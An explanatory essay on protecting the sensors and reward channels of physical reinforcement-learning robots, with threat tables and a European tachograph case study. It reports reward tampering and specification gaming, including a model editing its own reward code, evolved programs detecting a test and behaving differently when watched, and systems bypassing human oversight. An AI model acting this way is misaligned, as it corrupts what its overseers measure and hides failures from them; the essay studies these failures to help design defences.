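# Protecting the sensors and signals that reward physical AI agents

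## The path from the physical world to the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. For a robot, that number has to come from a physical instrument, such as a camera, a scale or a contact switch, and from the wiring and software behind it. Everything between an event in the world and the number computed from it is the robot's measurement channel. A robot strong enough to do useful work can usually also push or cover part of this channel, or make it give false readings, and training will favour such behaviour if it raises the number. Relevant work comes from machine learning research on agents that earn reward without doing the task, and from the much older field of security engineering, which studies people who fool sensors, defeat seals and forge readings.

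### Reinforcement learning in brief

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a learner that has to find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step t, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, S_t, and chooses an action, A_t. One step later, it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, which is a single number, and enters a new state, S_{t+1}. (Other authors give the reward the same index as the state it scores, so that R_t belongs to S_t.) The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on states.

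The textbook's chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a pick-and-place robot arm. Its actions are the voltages on the joint motors, its states are the latest joint angles and velocities, and its reward is +1 for each object it picks up and places, less a small penalty for jerky motion. Such work divides naturally into episodes, runs that end and then start again from a reset. Within an episode the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come:

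G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

where T is the final step. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the mathematical form of this loop. In it, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

Nothing in the loop records what caused a reward, so when a high reward follows an action, the learning algorithm tends to make that action more likely in similar states.

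### From the parcel to the number

For example, a warehouse robot might have to put parcels on a shelf. A camera on a post faces the shelf, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the camera's picture shows a parcel there and 0 when it does not.

The channel begins with the scene, which includes the parcel, the shelf, the overhead lamps and anything between the shelf and the lens. The lens projects an image onto a sensor chip, which turns light into voltages. Electronics in the camera digitise the voltages and send the data down a cable to a nearby computer, where software unpacks the frame, crops it to the shelf and shrinks it to a standard size. An evaluator, often a neural network trained on pictures of success and failure, then gives the image a score between 0 and 1. A line of code compares the score with a threshold and issues the reward. The computer records the reward with the picture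 and the accompanying action, and the learning algorithm draws its training examples from this record. At that stage, a reward caused by a reflection or a loose connector can look the same as one caused by a parcel.

Working systems have much the same structure. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains a robot arm at the chipmaker NVIDIA to insert memory modules and assemble parts of a data-centre computer. Two cameras are mounted on the arm. A learned classifier scores the observation, and the reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The rewards go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm repeatedly samples, so one false success can affect many updates. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies inside a learned simulation, uses a similar evaluator for a two-armed robot. Its image classifiers take the current views from the head and both wrists,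 with no information about the robot's actions or earlier frames, so they have little basis for telling how the scene came to look as it does. Once a classifier detects success, the reward stays on. This suits a task that is over once done, but it also means that a single frame misjudged as a success is enough to keep the reward on.

### Intended and observed reward

The intended reward is the one the designer would give if they saw what really happened at the shelf, while the observed reward is the one the channel delivers to the agent.

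In simulation, researchers can write down both the observed reward and the intended reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, gives each environment a performance function that the agent never sees. *MONA* (2025) includes a grid, usually four cells by four, where an agent earns +1 for every box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the ideal reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push all the boxes into the hole. With two boxes, its observed return is 2 and its ideal return is 0. On a real shelf, no instrument outputs the intended reward, so someone has to go and look.

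The measured reward can differ from the intended one even when the robot does nothing to cause it. Suppose glare on plastic wrapping makes the classifier report a parcel on an empty shelf. If the glare occurs at random, it mostly slows learning, because the usual methods average over noise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that do not average out because they depend on the state. If one bay of the shelf always catches the glare, working at that bay earns reward whether or not a parcel arrives, so the policy will drift towards it even though the sensor fault is accidental.

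In gaming, the channel works as built, but the measure is badly chosen. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. The hits were real, and the game counted them correctly. The warehouse robot could do something similar by repeatedly taking a parcel down and putting it back. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that makes messes because it earns reward for cleaning them up.

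Tampering changes the channel itself, so that its output no longer reflects the intended task. For example, the robot's elbow knocks the camera round until it faces a neighbouring bay that is already full. Tampering need not be deliberate. The knock may be an accident of early exploration, but a run of 1s follows it, so the algorithm treats it like any other action that precedes reward.

Published work does not always separate gaming from tampering this clearly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment leaves a loophole, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, treat interference with sensors as a kind of specification gaming, a common name for meeting the letter of an objective but missing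 its point. The distinction is still useful because gaming and tampering need different fixes. Rewarding the robot only once per parcel would stop it from shelving the same parcel all day, but no choice of measure helps when the camera faces the wrong way.

Some cases are hard to classify. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The weakness is in the sensor, but the robot causes the failure by standing in the shower. This counts as tampering if the test is whether the channel was changed.

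### Altering the reward function or altering its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the difference between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. The reward function is the program that turns information about the state into a number. An agent tampers with the function when it influences the program, or the human feedback that trains it, in a way that breaks the conditions the designer was relying on. The warehouse robot could do this by lowering the classifier's threshold or adding mislabelled pictures to its next round of training. Input tampering leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information. The paper's example is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

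A robot's sensor input is probably more exposed than its reward calculation, because its arm can reach a camera lens more easily than code on another machine. Gipiškis and colleagues judge that interference with sensors applies especially to embodied systems, while alteration of the reward calculation applies especially to software agents such as coding assistants.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues put the input problem in one formula:

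O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

Here S_t is the state of the world, in particular its task-relevant features, such as whether a parcel is on the shelf. O_t is the observation that reaches the reward function, in this case the camera frame. Θ_t (theta) describes the relation between the two, including where the camera points, how clean the lens is, and what is in front of it. The reward function uses O_t to calculate the reward, so a change in Θ_t can change the reward just as moving a parcel can.

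Some change in the relation Θ_t is normal. A camera on a robot's head, for example, gives a different view whenever the head turns. Under this definition, tampering means pushing the relation outside its intended range of variation. The relation is also tied to task-relevant features rather than the full state, which matters when a photograph of a parcel is placed in front of a camera. The camera is in one sense working perfectly, since its picture shows whatever is there, but the link between that picture and the presence of a parcel has changed. The designer must still specify the intended range, which may not be easy for a moving camera in a cluttered building.

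They then draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows mark which variables can affect which, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its rewards. Two routes lead from the first action to the next reward:

A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → O_2 → R_2

On the upper route, the robot shelves a parcel, which changes the picture and therefore the reward. On the lower route, the robot leaves the parcel on the floor and changes how the picture depends on the shelf. The designer wants the robot to earn its reward by the upper route, but both routes lead to the same reward, R_2, and the agent is maximising the sum of its rewards.

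### Fake diamonds on the lens

A small grid world illustrates the lower route. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles to its upper right. The reward function uses the same view and sets the reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles represent Θ. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to part of the view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens, which move with it wherever it walks. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all.

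In the illustrated layout, the intended behavior is to step up once and then move right, which brings the only diamond on the board to the goal area and raises both observed and intended reward. The policy with the highest observed reward instead keeps returning to the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then walks to the goal area. There, the reward function counts a diamond on every goal tile in view, even though the real diamond has not moved.

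Whether such a detour increases the agent's reward depends on things the diagram leaves out, like the length of the episode and the distance to the special tile. An arrow from one variable to another means only that the second can depend on the first, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result. If a path runs from the decision through some variable to the agent's utility, at least one model with that graph gives the agent an incentive to control the variable, and if there is no such path, no model does. A missing arrow is therefore useful, because the incentives it rules out stay ruled out however capable the agent becomes. But in a warehouse, whether an arrow runs from the robot's actions to Θ depends on brackets, reach and sight lines, which somebody has to check.

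An agent can also have an incentive not to fool its camera. When the policy and reward function share a camera, as in the grid world, an agent that covers the lens with fakes loses information it may need later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that this incentive disappears when the reward function has its own camera. A latched reward would also weaken it, since the robot needs to fool the camera only once and has little use for its sight afterwards.

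An agent can also have an incentive to control a variable without intending to control it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive of this kind depends only on whether an optimal policy would gain from controlling the variable. Not every robot will find a way to tamper, either. In 2021, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues thought that agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That judgement is now dated for software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds gaming across a wide range of environments, and reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised its rate by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of open-source models. These results come from language models gaming their tasks, so they do not show how soon robots will tamper with their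 sensors, but they do suggest that training on reward can strengthen a tendency to look for shortcuts.

### The assumption of a secure reward

In the standard formalism, as Sutton and Barto describe it, a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware are part of the environment. They also place the reward computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This is harmless for a board game in a simulator. In a warehouse, though, the computation starts at a camera, which the robot can bump into. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that even an abstract score needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it. In *REALab*, a simulator that stores the reward in movable blocks, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the agent cannot interfere with this process.

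The mathematics still works when the assumption fails. If the camera's aim counts as part of the state, the optimal policy may simply be to turn the camera. There is no second reward function by which to judge that result wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that, inside a standard MDP, nobody can tell tampering with the reward function from good play, because the difference depends on which part of the environment one reads as the reward function.

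Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dropped the assumption. They gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. The box takes the world's true output, applies a function the agent has chosen, and passes the result to the agent. A reward-maximising agent can set the box to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

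They argue that the agent will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the agent's degree of belief that the box exists, and r the average reward from honest work, between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), even assuming a perfect score if there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 91% if honest work earns 0.9 and about 56% if it earns 0.2, so delusion becomes attractive sooner when the task is hard. No computer could run these agents exactly, and the result concerns which action maximises reward, which is not the same as what a training run will produce.

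The missing second reward function appears in the 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. Their corrupt reward MDP adds a corruption function C, which takes the state s and the true reward there and returns the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The corruption function C returns the true reward unchanged at a working shelf camera, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. A learner's regret is the true reward it forgoes compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest regret any policy could suffer. The robot's data fit both a world where the shower reward is false and one where the cake reward is false, so it may be pursuing false reward whether it stays in the shower or bakes cakes. In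 *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) use a different argument to reach the related conclusion that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designer.

Guaranteeing the reward in certain states, such as those in the laboratory, and limiting how many other states are corrupt may not prevent an agent from performing badly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that, even with these safeguards, there are sets of environments in which an ordinary reward maximiser has a worst-case average regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states and 1 is the largest possible reward. With a hundred states, that is 0.99. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does no better. Their positive results depend on giving the agent richer data or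 using randomness to weaken its optimisation.

An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so if the reward signal there is corrupt, the agent never gets evidence that it is wrong. Once the warehouse robot has knocked its camera towards the full bay, every further reward of 1 comes through that same camera, and longer training only adds more of them.

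## Deciding what could go wrong and who could cause it

If the warehouse camera now faces the full bay, the robot's elbow may have pushed it there, the bracket may have worked loose, or a shift manager with a quota may have turned it on purpose. The picture and the reward are the same in each case, but the remedy differs. A stiffer bracket deals with the first two causes but does little to stop a manager who has the tools to move the camera. A designer therefore needs to list the false readings that could occur and, for each one, the accidents, people and learned behaviours that could produce it. Security engineers call this threat modelling.

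### Drawing up the list

Engineers have traditionally treated random faults and unintended interactions as safety problems, and deliberate attacks as security problems. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots run by learned models, argues that the two often converge in these robots, because a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perception error. This is a reason to list the false readings a reward channel could produce first, and then look for their causes.

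One method the survey names for identifying threats is the attack tree, which starts from an unwanted outcome and branches into the ways it could happen. In the warehouse, the unwanted outcome is a reward of 1 with no new parcel on the shelf. The first branches follow the channel: something in the scene looks like a new parcel, the camera faces the wrong way, the picture changes on its way to the computer, the evaluator misjudges it, or the stored record is wrong. Each branch divides again. For example, the thing that looks like a new parcel could be a reflection, a photograph, or a real parcel in the robot's gripper.

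A tree like this can grow indefinitely, so it helps to record a few facts about each branch. Feng and colleagues describe an attack by its entry point, the path along which the error spreads, the interface it crosses between parts of the system, its physical consequence, and its stealth or persistence. Persistence matters more for a reward channel than for many other uses of a sensor. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle can usually drive on once the phantom has gone, but a false reward stays in the replay buffer even after someone has straightened the camera. The facts for each branch should therefore include which stored episodes the threat would contaminate and whether anyone could find and remove them.

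The survey attributes sensor trouble to wear, weather, calibration drift and attackers, but not to the robot itself. It treats reward hacking as a problem of planning software, so a policy that interferes with its own sensors does not fit well under either heading.

### Faults, outsiders and operators

A random fault can occur anywhere in the channel, including places no arm could reach, such as a solder joint inside the camera. It involves no motive or knowledge of the reward. Engineers can estimate its frequency from past failures, but the estimate may not hold once a learner responds to the fault. For example, a loose connector might freeze the camera's picture once in ten thousand episodes. This would be a nuisance for a fixed program, but a learner would receive a run of undeserved reward if the picture froze on a full shelf. If the arm can repeat the jolt that caused the freeze, freezes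 may become more frequent.

Outside attackers have knowledge and a motive, but usually poor access. They can buy the same model of camera, study it and arrive with an attack that works. They may get few tries at the real installation, since each one risks discovery. A survey by Feng and colleagues collects many demonstrations of spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it registers as real. Researchers have put phantom objects into the readings of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and have used sound to make motion sensors register movement that never happened. Much of this work concerns vehicles and drones, where an attacker might want a crash or a theft. It's less obvious why a stranger would give a warehouse robot unearned reward, but one possible motive is sabotage. The survey also describes a contaminated training set that leaves a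 policy behaving normally until a particular scene triggers something unsafe.

Operators have far better access. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes robot soccer experiments in which a person puts the robot and the ball back in place after every episode. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot that people had to pick up and turn round whenever it neared the edge of the training area. Learning continued while they carried it, so the researchers set the reward to 0 whenever the robot detected no foot contact. That rule guards against the effects of honest help, but a supervisor whose bonus depends on the success rate, or a supplier who has to pass an acceptance test, might help the robot dishonestly, for instance by leaving a parcel on the shelf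 before the episode starts. Such a person knows which measurement matters, can try again every shift, and can stop when somebody is watching.

### What sets the agent apart

The robot's access to the sensors begins with its own body, which often carries them. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained another four-legged robot, using an estimate of its body's velocity as the main reward signal. Unless they smoothed the joint commands, an untrained policy's jittery movements made that estimate, and therefore the reward, inaccurate.

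A learner starts with no knowledge of the reward channel and learns about it from the scores. Smith and colleagues' robot acted every 0.05 seconds, received a reward each time, and learned to walk within about 20,000 steps, or 20 minutes. When the reward is a graded number, a learner can tell at every step how close it came to succeeding, whereas a burglar who tries ten ways past an alarm rarely finds out which one nearly worked.

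Still, twenty thousand steps do not cover everything a robot could do. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, gave a simulated arm the task of reaching for a target and added a hidden bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 consecutive steps. The bonus stood in for a button that tampers with the reward. Random movement was very unlikely to trigger it, but a standard learning algorithm found it consistently once the target happened to fall inside the region, because doing the task then held the arm there. So whoever draws up the list should look at where the work sends the arm. A camera bracket beside a bay that the robot serves a hundred times a day is more exposed than one it could touch only with an unusual movement.

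Tampering does not require intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a system that used an artificial version of natural selection to repair faulty programs. It scored each candidate program by comparing the output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. This is tampering under the definition used here, although evolved code cannot intend anything.

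Deterrence, which ordinary security relies on heavily, therefore does not work on a policy. A visible guard or the threat of dismissal changes what a person does, but being caught matters for the robot only if it changes the reward or decides which version of the policy survives. In that case, selection can favour policies that evade detection, even though nobody is trying to evade it. The same collection describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested every mutant of a self-copying program in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Some of the tasks the programs performed sped up their copying, and when he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, they began performing those tasks only part of the time. As a result, some programs passed the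 test and copied faster afterwards.

The agent is weaker than a human attacker in one respect, because it can do only what its actuators and software permissions allow. In the soccer experiments, the policy sets just three numbers (forward, sideways and turning speed) and a separate controller moves the legs. The robot can't buy a second camera to practise on or return later with a ladder. A designer can often rule out a whole branch of the tree for the robot by measuring its reach or checking its network access, but ruling out the same branch for a person is much harder.

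### Misleading rewards on real robots

Smith and colleagues' robot is a clear case of gaming. Its reward depended on forward speed, which in early trials they measured along the robot's own forward axis. When the robot pitches nose-down, that axis points towards the floor, so falling quickly counted as moving forward quickly, and the robot dived onto its head. This could happen even with an accurate velocity reading, so a better sensor would not have helped. The researchers instead changed the measure by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case from 1994, in which Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground velocity and they evolved to be tall and fall over.

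The same project also had a sensor fault. Indoors, a virtual-reality tracking system measured the velocity used in the reward. That system was not viable outdoors, so the researchers switched to an estimator on the robot, which combined acceleration readings with the movement of the legs. The estimator was significantly less accurate than the tracking system and systematically read too low, but the robot still learned to walk. The shape of the reward probably helped. The reward was at its maximum between the target speed and twice that speed, and fell on either side. If the estimate is low by a constant proportion, a slow robot still earns more by speeding up, though it has to go faster than intended to earn the full reward.

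An error that changes with the robot's behaviour is more worrying. The robot of Bohlinger and colleagues had no foot contact sensors, so its estimator treated all four feet as always on the ground. A foot swinging forward through the air then looks like a planted foot pushing the body backwards, which lowers the speed estimate. The size of the error therefore depends on the gait, which the policy controls. The researchers describe this as a limit on learning, not as something the robot exploited, so it counts as a fault. But in one of their tasks, the reward rose with estimated forward speed, without the upper limit that Smith and colleagues used, so any movement that inflated the estimate would have raised the reward. A motion capture system would have been more accurate but would have confined the robot to the laboratory.

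Opryshko and colleagues show in simulation what could happen if a robot's movement could make its sensor misreport. They gave a four-legged walker extra reward when it combined high speed with hard impacts, to imitate an accelerometer that overloads and reports too much velocity. They gave a two-legged runner extra reward when it ran fast with its front end close to the ground, to imitate an optical speed sensor working at too short a range. Ordinary learners exploited both, and the walker ended up with a lower true score than one trained without the bonus. The experiments suggest that a learner will find such a failure if ordinary practice brings the learner close enough to it, but they don't establish how often real sensors fail this way, because the researchers wrote the failures into the reward themselves.

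Gao and colleagues planned for bad position estimates when they trained a humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal using only its onboard sensors. The robot often lost sight of the ball, and if the estimated position jumped when the ball came back into view, the jump could look like progress. They therefore gave rewards for approaching the ball, facing it and moving it towards the goal only while the robot tracked it continuously. Losing sight of the ball brought a penalty that grew for half a second. The largest reward, a bonus of 10 for a goal, still depended on the ball's estimated position, so the researchers expected some false goals and assessed real ones separately. The errors they describe are accidental faults, and the separate count is a small independent audit. More generally, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards on physical quantities that others can verify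 and checking them against independently assessed outcomes. Learned visual rewards can also mislead on real hardware. In *CriticHack* (2026), 24.2% of 120 trials of policies trained on one such reward ended in wrong-object failures.

No deployed robot is publicly known to have altered the sensor that supplies its reward. The nearest published cases come from research. *AI Finds A Way* mentions systems that bypassed human oversight on physical manipulation tasks, among 26 anecdotes gathered mostly from the researchers involved. The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company has little reason to announce such an incident and might not notice it.

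### Circuits that exploited the test bench

Work on evolved electronics is closer to the problem, because an algorithm optimised physical hardware against a physical measurement. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes an evolutionary algorithm that connected ten transistors through programmable switches, tested each physical circuit and bred new ones from those that scored well. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Circuits scored higher for stronger output and for a stable frequency close to the target. Random transistor circuits hardly ever oscillate, so to get evolution started, Layzell had to reward strong output even when it was noise.

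He had foreseen one false signal, the 50-hertz hum of the British mains. The score gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 hertz, so the hum could not pass for oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but the researchers found that they did not oscillate stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. This was gaming, because the meter measured the signal that reached it and the score did not depend on where that signal came from.

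In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it. This case is harder to classify because the channel was unchanged and the reading was correct, though only while the oscilloscope was attached. Unplugging the oscilloscope exposed the problem at once, but no change to the scoring formula would have, even though the behavior could naturally be called gaming. A threat list should therefore include the measuring instrument and whatever else is switched on nearby. Mains hum was an obvious candidate, and the circuits used two others.

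### Tampering by language models

Some of the clearest evidence of tampering by trained AI models comes from software, where the reward calculation may be a file that the agent can edit. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to do so. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks made no attempt in 100,000 trials. The set-up was artificial and the model is now old, but more recent work provides similar evidence, including the study of reasoning models described earlier. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that large pretrained models can make familiar failures of this kind much worse.

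Among robots, these results matter most for those that use a language model to plan their actions. An ordinary policy has to discover by trial and error that the camera affects the reward, but a language model may already have learned from text what cameras do and how training works. The designer should therefore assume that such a robot starts with more knowledge and needs fewer attempts before it first succeeds in tampering with its reward.

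### A threat table for the warehouse robot

The table below applies the comparison to the parcel robot, with examples in each cell. The robot's column assumes an ordinary learned policy with no access to the computer that calculates the reward. In that column, the entries for the shelf and the camera post deserve attention first because the robot's daily work already brings its arm close to those parts.

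| Part of the channel | Random fault | Outside attacker | Operator with a motive | The robot itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Glare on plastic wrapping looks like a parcel | Places a picture of a parcel in view | Leaves a parcel on the shelf before the episode | Takes a parcel down and puts it back (gaming); holds a parcel in front of the lens (tampering) |
| Camera | The bracket slips or dirt builds up on the lens | Shines a light into the lens | Turns the camera towards a full bay | Knocks the camera towards a full bay (tampering) |
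| Cable and electronics | A loose connector freezes the last picture | Substitutes another video signal | Plugs in a different camera | Snags the cable and freezes a picture of a full shelf (tampering) |
| Software and evaluator | An update crops the picture wrongly; new packaging confuses the classifier | Corrupts an update or the training pictures | Lowers the threshold for success | Settles on arrangements that the classifier mistakes for success (gaming) |
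| Record | A clock error pairs rewards with the wrong pictures | Alters stored episodes | Deletes failed episodes | No direct route, but false rewards from the rows above collect here |

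## Choosing where to put the measuring instrument

The parcel robot's camera stands on a post beside the shelf, where the arm passes it all day. The designer could armour the post, or mount the camera on the robot or the ceiling instead. The reward could also come from somebody else's instrument, such as the scanner the customer uses to count parcels on arrival.

### On the robot, in the room or in other hands

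A camera on the robot's wrist follows the work and can see into a slot that the gripper would hide from a ceiling camera. NVIDIA's memory-module robot takes its rewards from cameras on its arm. But every movement of the arm changes the view. In their 2021 analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues allow for some normal variation in how a picture relates to the task. That allowance has to be very wide for a wrist camera but can be narrow for a ceiling camera. The same floor bolt should appear at the same spot in every picture from the ceiling camera, so a change in its position shows that something has moved.

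However, a ceiling camera covers only the area below it, and the arm blocks its view just as it sets the parcel down, so the evaluator may have to wait until the arm moves away. The camera also limits the robot to one room, as the indoor tracking system did in *A Walk in the Park*.

Neither the robot nor a shift manager with a quota can reach the customer's scanner. But its count arrives hours later and covers a whole delivery, so it suits an independent audit better than rewarding single actions. The customer may also have a motive to undercount if the bill depends on the total. Nuclear inspectors accept the expense of independent measurement, installing their own cameras in the plants they monitor, because they cannot simply trust the operator.

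The entries below are rough judgements for a warehouse, not measurements.

| | On the robot | Fixed in the workspace | Held by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Often within reach of the robot's own limbs | Can be beyond the arm, though a person with a ladder can get to it | Beyond the robot and usually beyond its operator |
| Occlusion | Follows the work, but the gripper or load can fill the view | The arm and load block the view at times | Often sees only the finished result |
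| Cost | One set per robot | One set per work area, with mounts and cables | Fees or staff time, and a delay |
| Calibration | Knocks and joint wear upset it | Fixed landmarks make drift easy to spot | Depends on the other party's care |
| Outside the laboratory | Works wherever the robot goes | Works only where somebody has installed it | Works only where the other party has equipment |

### The tachograph and the magnet

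Road haulage has a long public record of using a measuring instrument carried by the party it measures. European law limits a lorry driver to nine hours at the wheel on most days and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A device in the cab, the tachograph, records driving time and breaks. Drivers and their employers have a reason to falsify these records, because staff costs make up 30% to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). They also control the vehicle between inspections.

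The first compulsory tachographs, from 1986, recorded the driver's activities on a waxed paper disc. A digital version became compulsory in new vehicles in May 2006. Its motion sensor at the gearbox sends an encrypted signal by cable to a unit in the cab, which stores the driver's hours in its memory and on the driver's personal chip card.

The 2011 assessment reports that enforcement bodies widely agreed this record was tamper-proof. It also reports that drivers were defeating it with magnets, that companies sold products for doing so, and that television programmes in three countries had explained the method. A magnetic field can disturb the sensor's detection of movement. Encryption does not help against this because the reading is already false when the sensor encrypts it, so the cab unit receives a properly protected message with the wrong speed.

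*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* named magnets as a threat and made two changes for new equipment from October 2012. Motion sensors had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to them in a way that made the cab unit store a fault. The cab unit also had to check the sensor against at least one independent source of motion information. The 2011 assessment expected this to be satellite positioning, mobile-phone positioning or another moving part of the vehicle. If the sensor reported zero speed while the other source showed movement for more than one uninterrupted minute, the unit recorded a "vehicle motion conflict".

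The compulsory check therefore covered the profitable error, driving time recorded as rest. An alarm for other disagreements about speed was optional. The rule did not require the unit to correct the record or stop the lorry in either case. The unit stored the times of the conflict and the cards in use, which an inspector might read later. Older vehicles kept their old equipment because the regulation did not require anyone to replace a working unit. The Commission itself judged that the new rules would make manipulation more complicated but not impossible.

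The tachograph system had other weaknesses besides magnets. Some of the prescribed encryption had already fallen below the strength certifiers were asking for, and the rules had no way to keep up with progress in code-breaking. The workshops that installed and calibrated tachographs were another weakness. When the digital device arrived, the authorities tried to exclude analogue workshops with a history of fraud, a group the assessment puts at around 30%.

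### Satellites, certificates and roadside readers

The next generation, the smart tachograph, became compulsory in newly registered vehicles in June 2019. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires it to record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. Its satellite receiver doesn't depend on the gearbox, so a magnet placed there doesn't affect it. But the receiver is still in the same vehicle, in the custody of the same people, and it adds a new vulnerability to spoofing.

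Smart tachographs took years to gain authentication of the satellite signal. The rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) called for a second version that would authenticate signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, once Galileo offered this. Version 2 became compulsory in new vehicles in August 2023. Eurowag, a company that sells services to hauliers, says in *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026) that the final form, which uses Galileo's authentication service, did not become compulsory for every newly registered vehicle until 24 December 2025. The service lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo, but it does not by itself prove that the receiver is where the lorry is.

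Before a manufacturer can sell a tachograph, it must obtain a security certificate and certificates that the device works and is compatible with other equipment. A change that would require a new security certificate also requires a new approval of the whole type. These checks test the design and can't guarantee the condition of a particular unit on the road. German police stopped a lorry that had first been registered less than two weeks earlier. According to the trade news site trans.info, its tachograph was no longer in the state its manufacturer had intended. Irregular driving records had made the officers suspicious, and measurements of the unit's power consumption supported their suspicion.

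Smart tachographs also contain a short-range radio that lets officers read certain data from a passing vehicle. Trans.info reports that Germany's Federal Office for Logistics and Mobility took 750,000 such readings in 2023 and a million between January and October 2024. The site also reports that enforcement authorities throughout the EU had to have readers by August 2024, but some countries missed the deadline. Remote readings only help officers decide which vehicles to stop, and officers still have to inspect those vehicles physically. The driver doesn't control the reader, which is an advantage, but the data it receives still come from the device in the cab.

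### Whether manipulation fell

Data on tachograph fraud are poor, and the European Commission had no historical figures when it wrote its 2011 assessment. For 2007 and 2008, member states reported about 300,000 recording-equipment offences in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3%. Police organisations estimated informally that magnets and similar devices accounted for about 30% of tachograph offences, and misuse of driver cards for about 40%.

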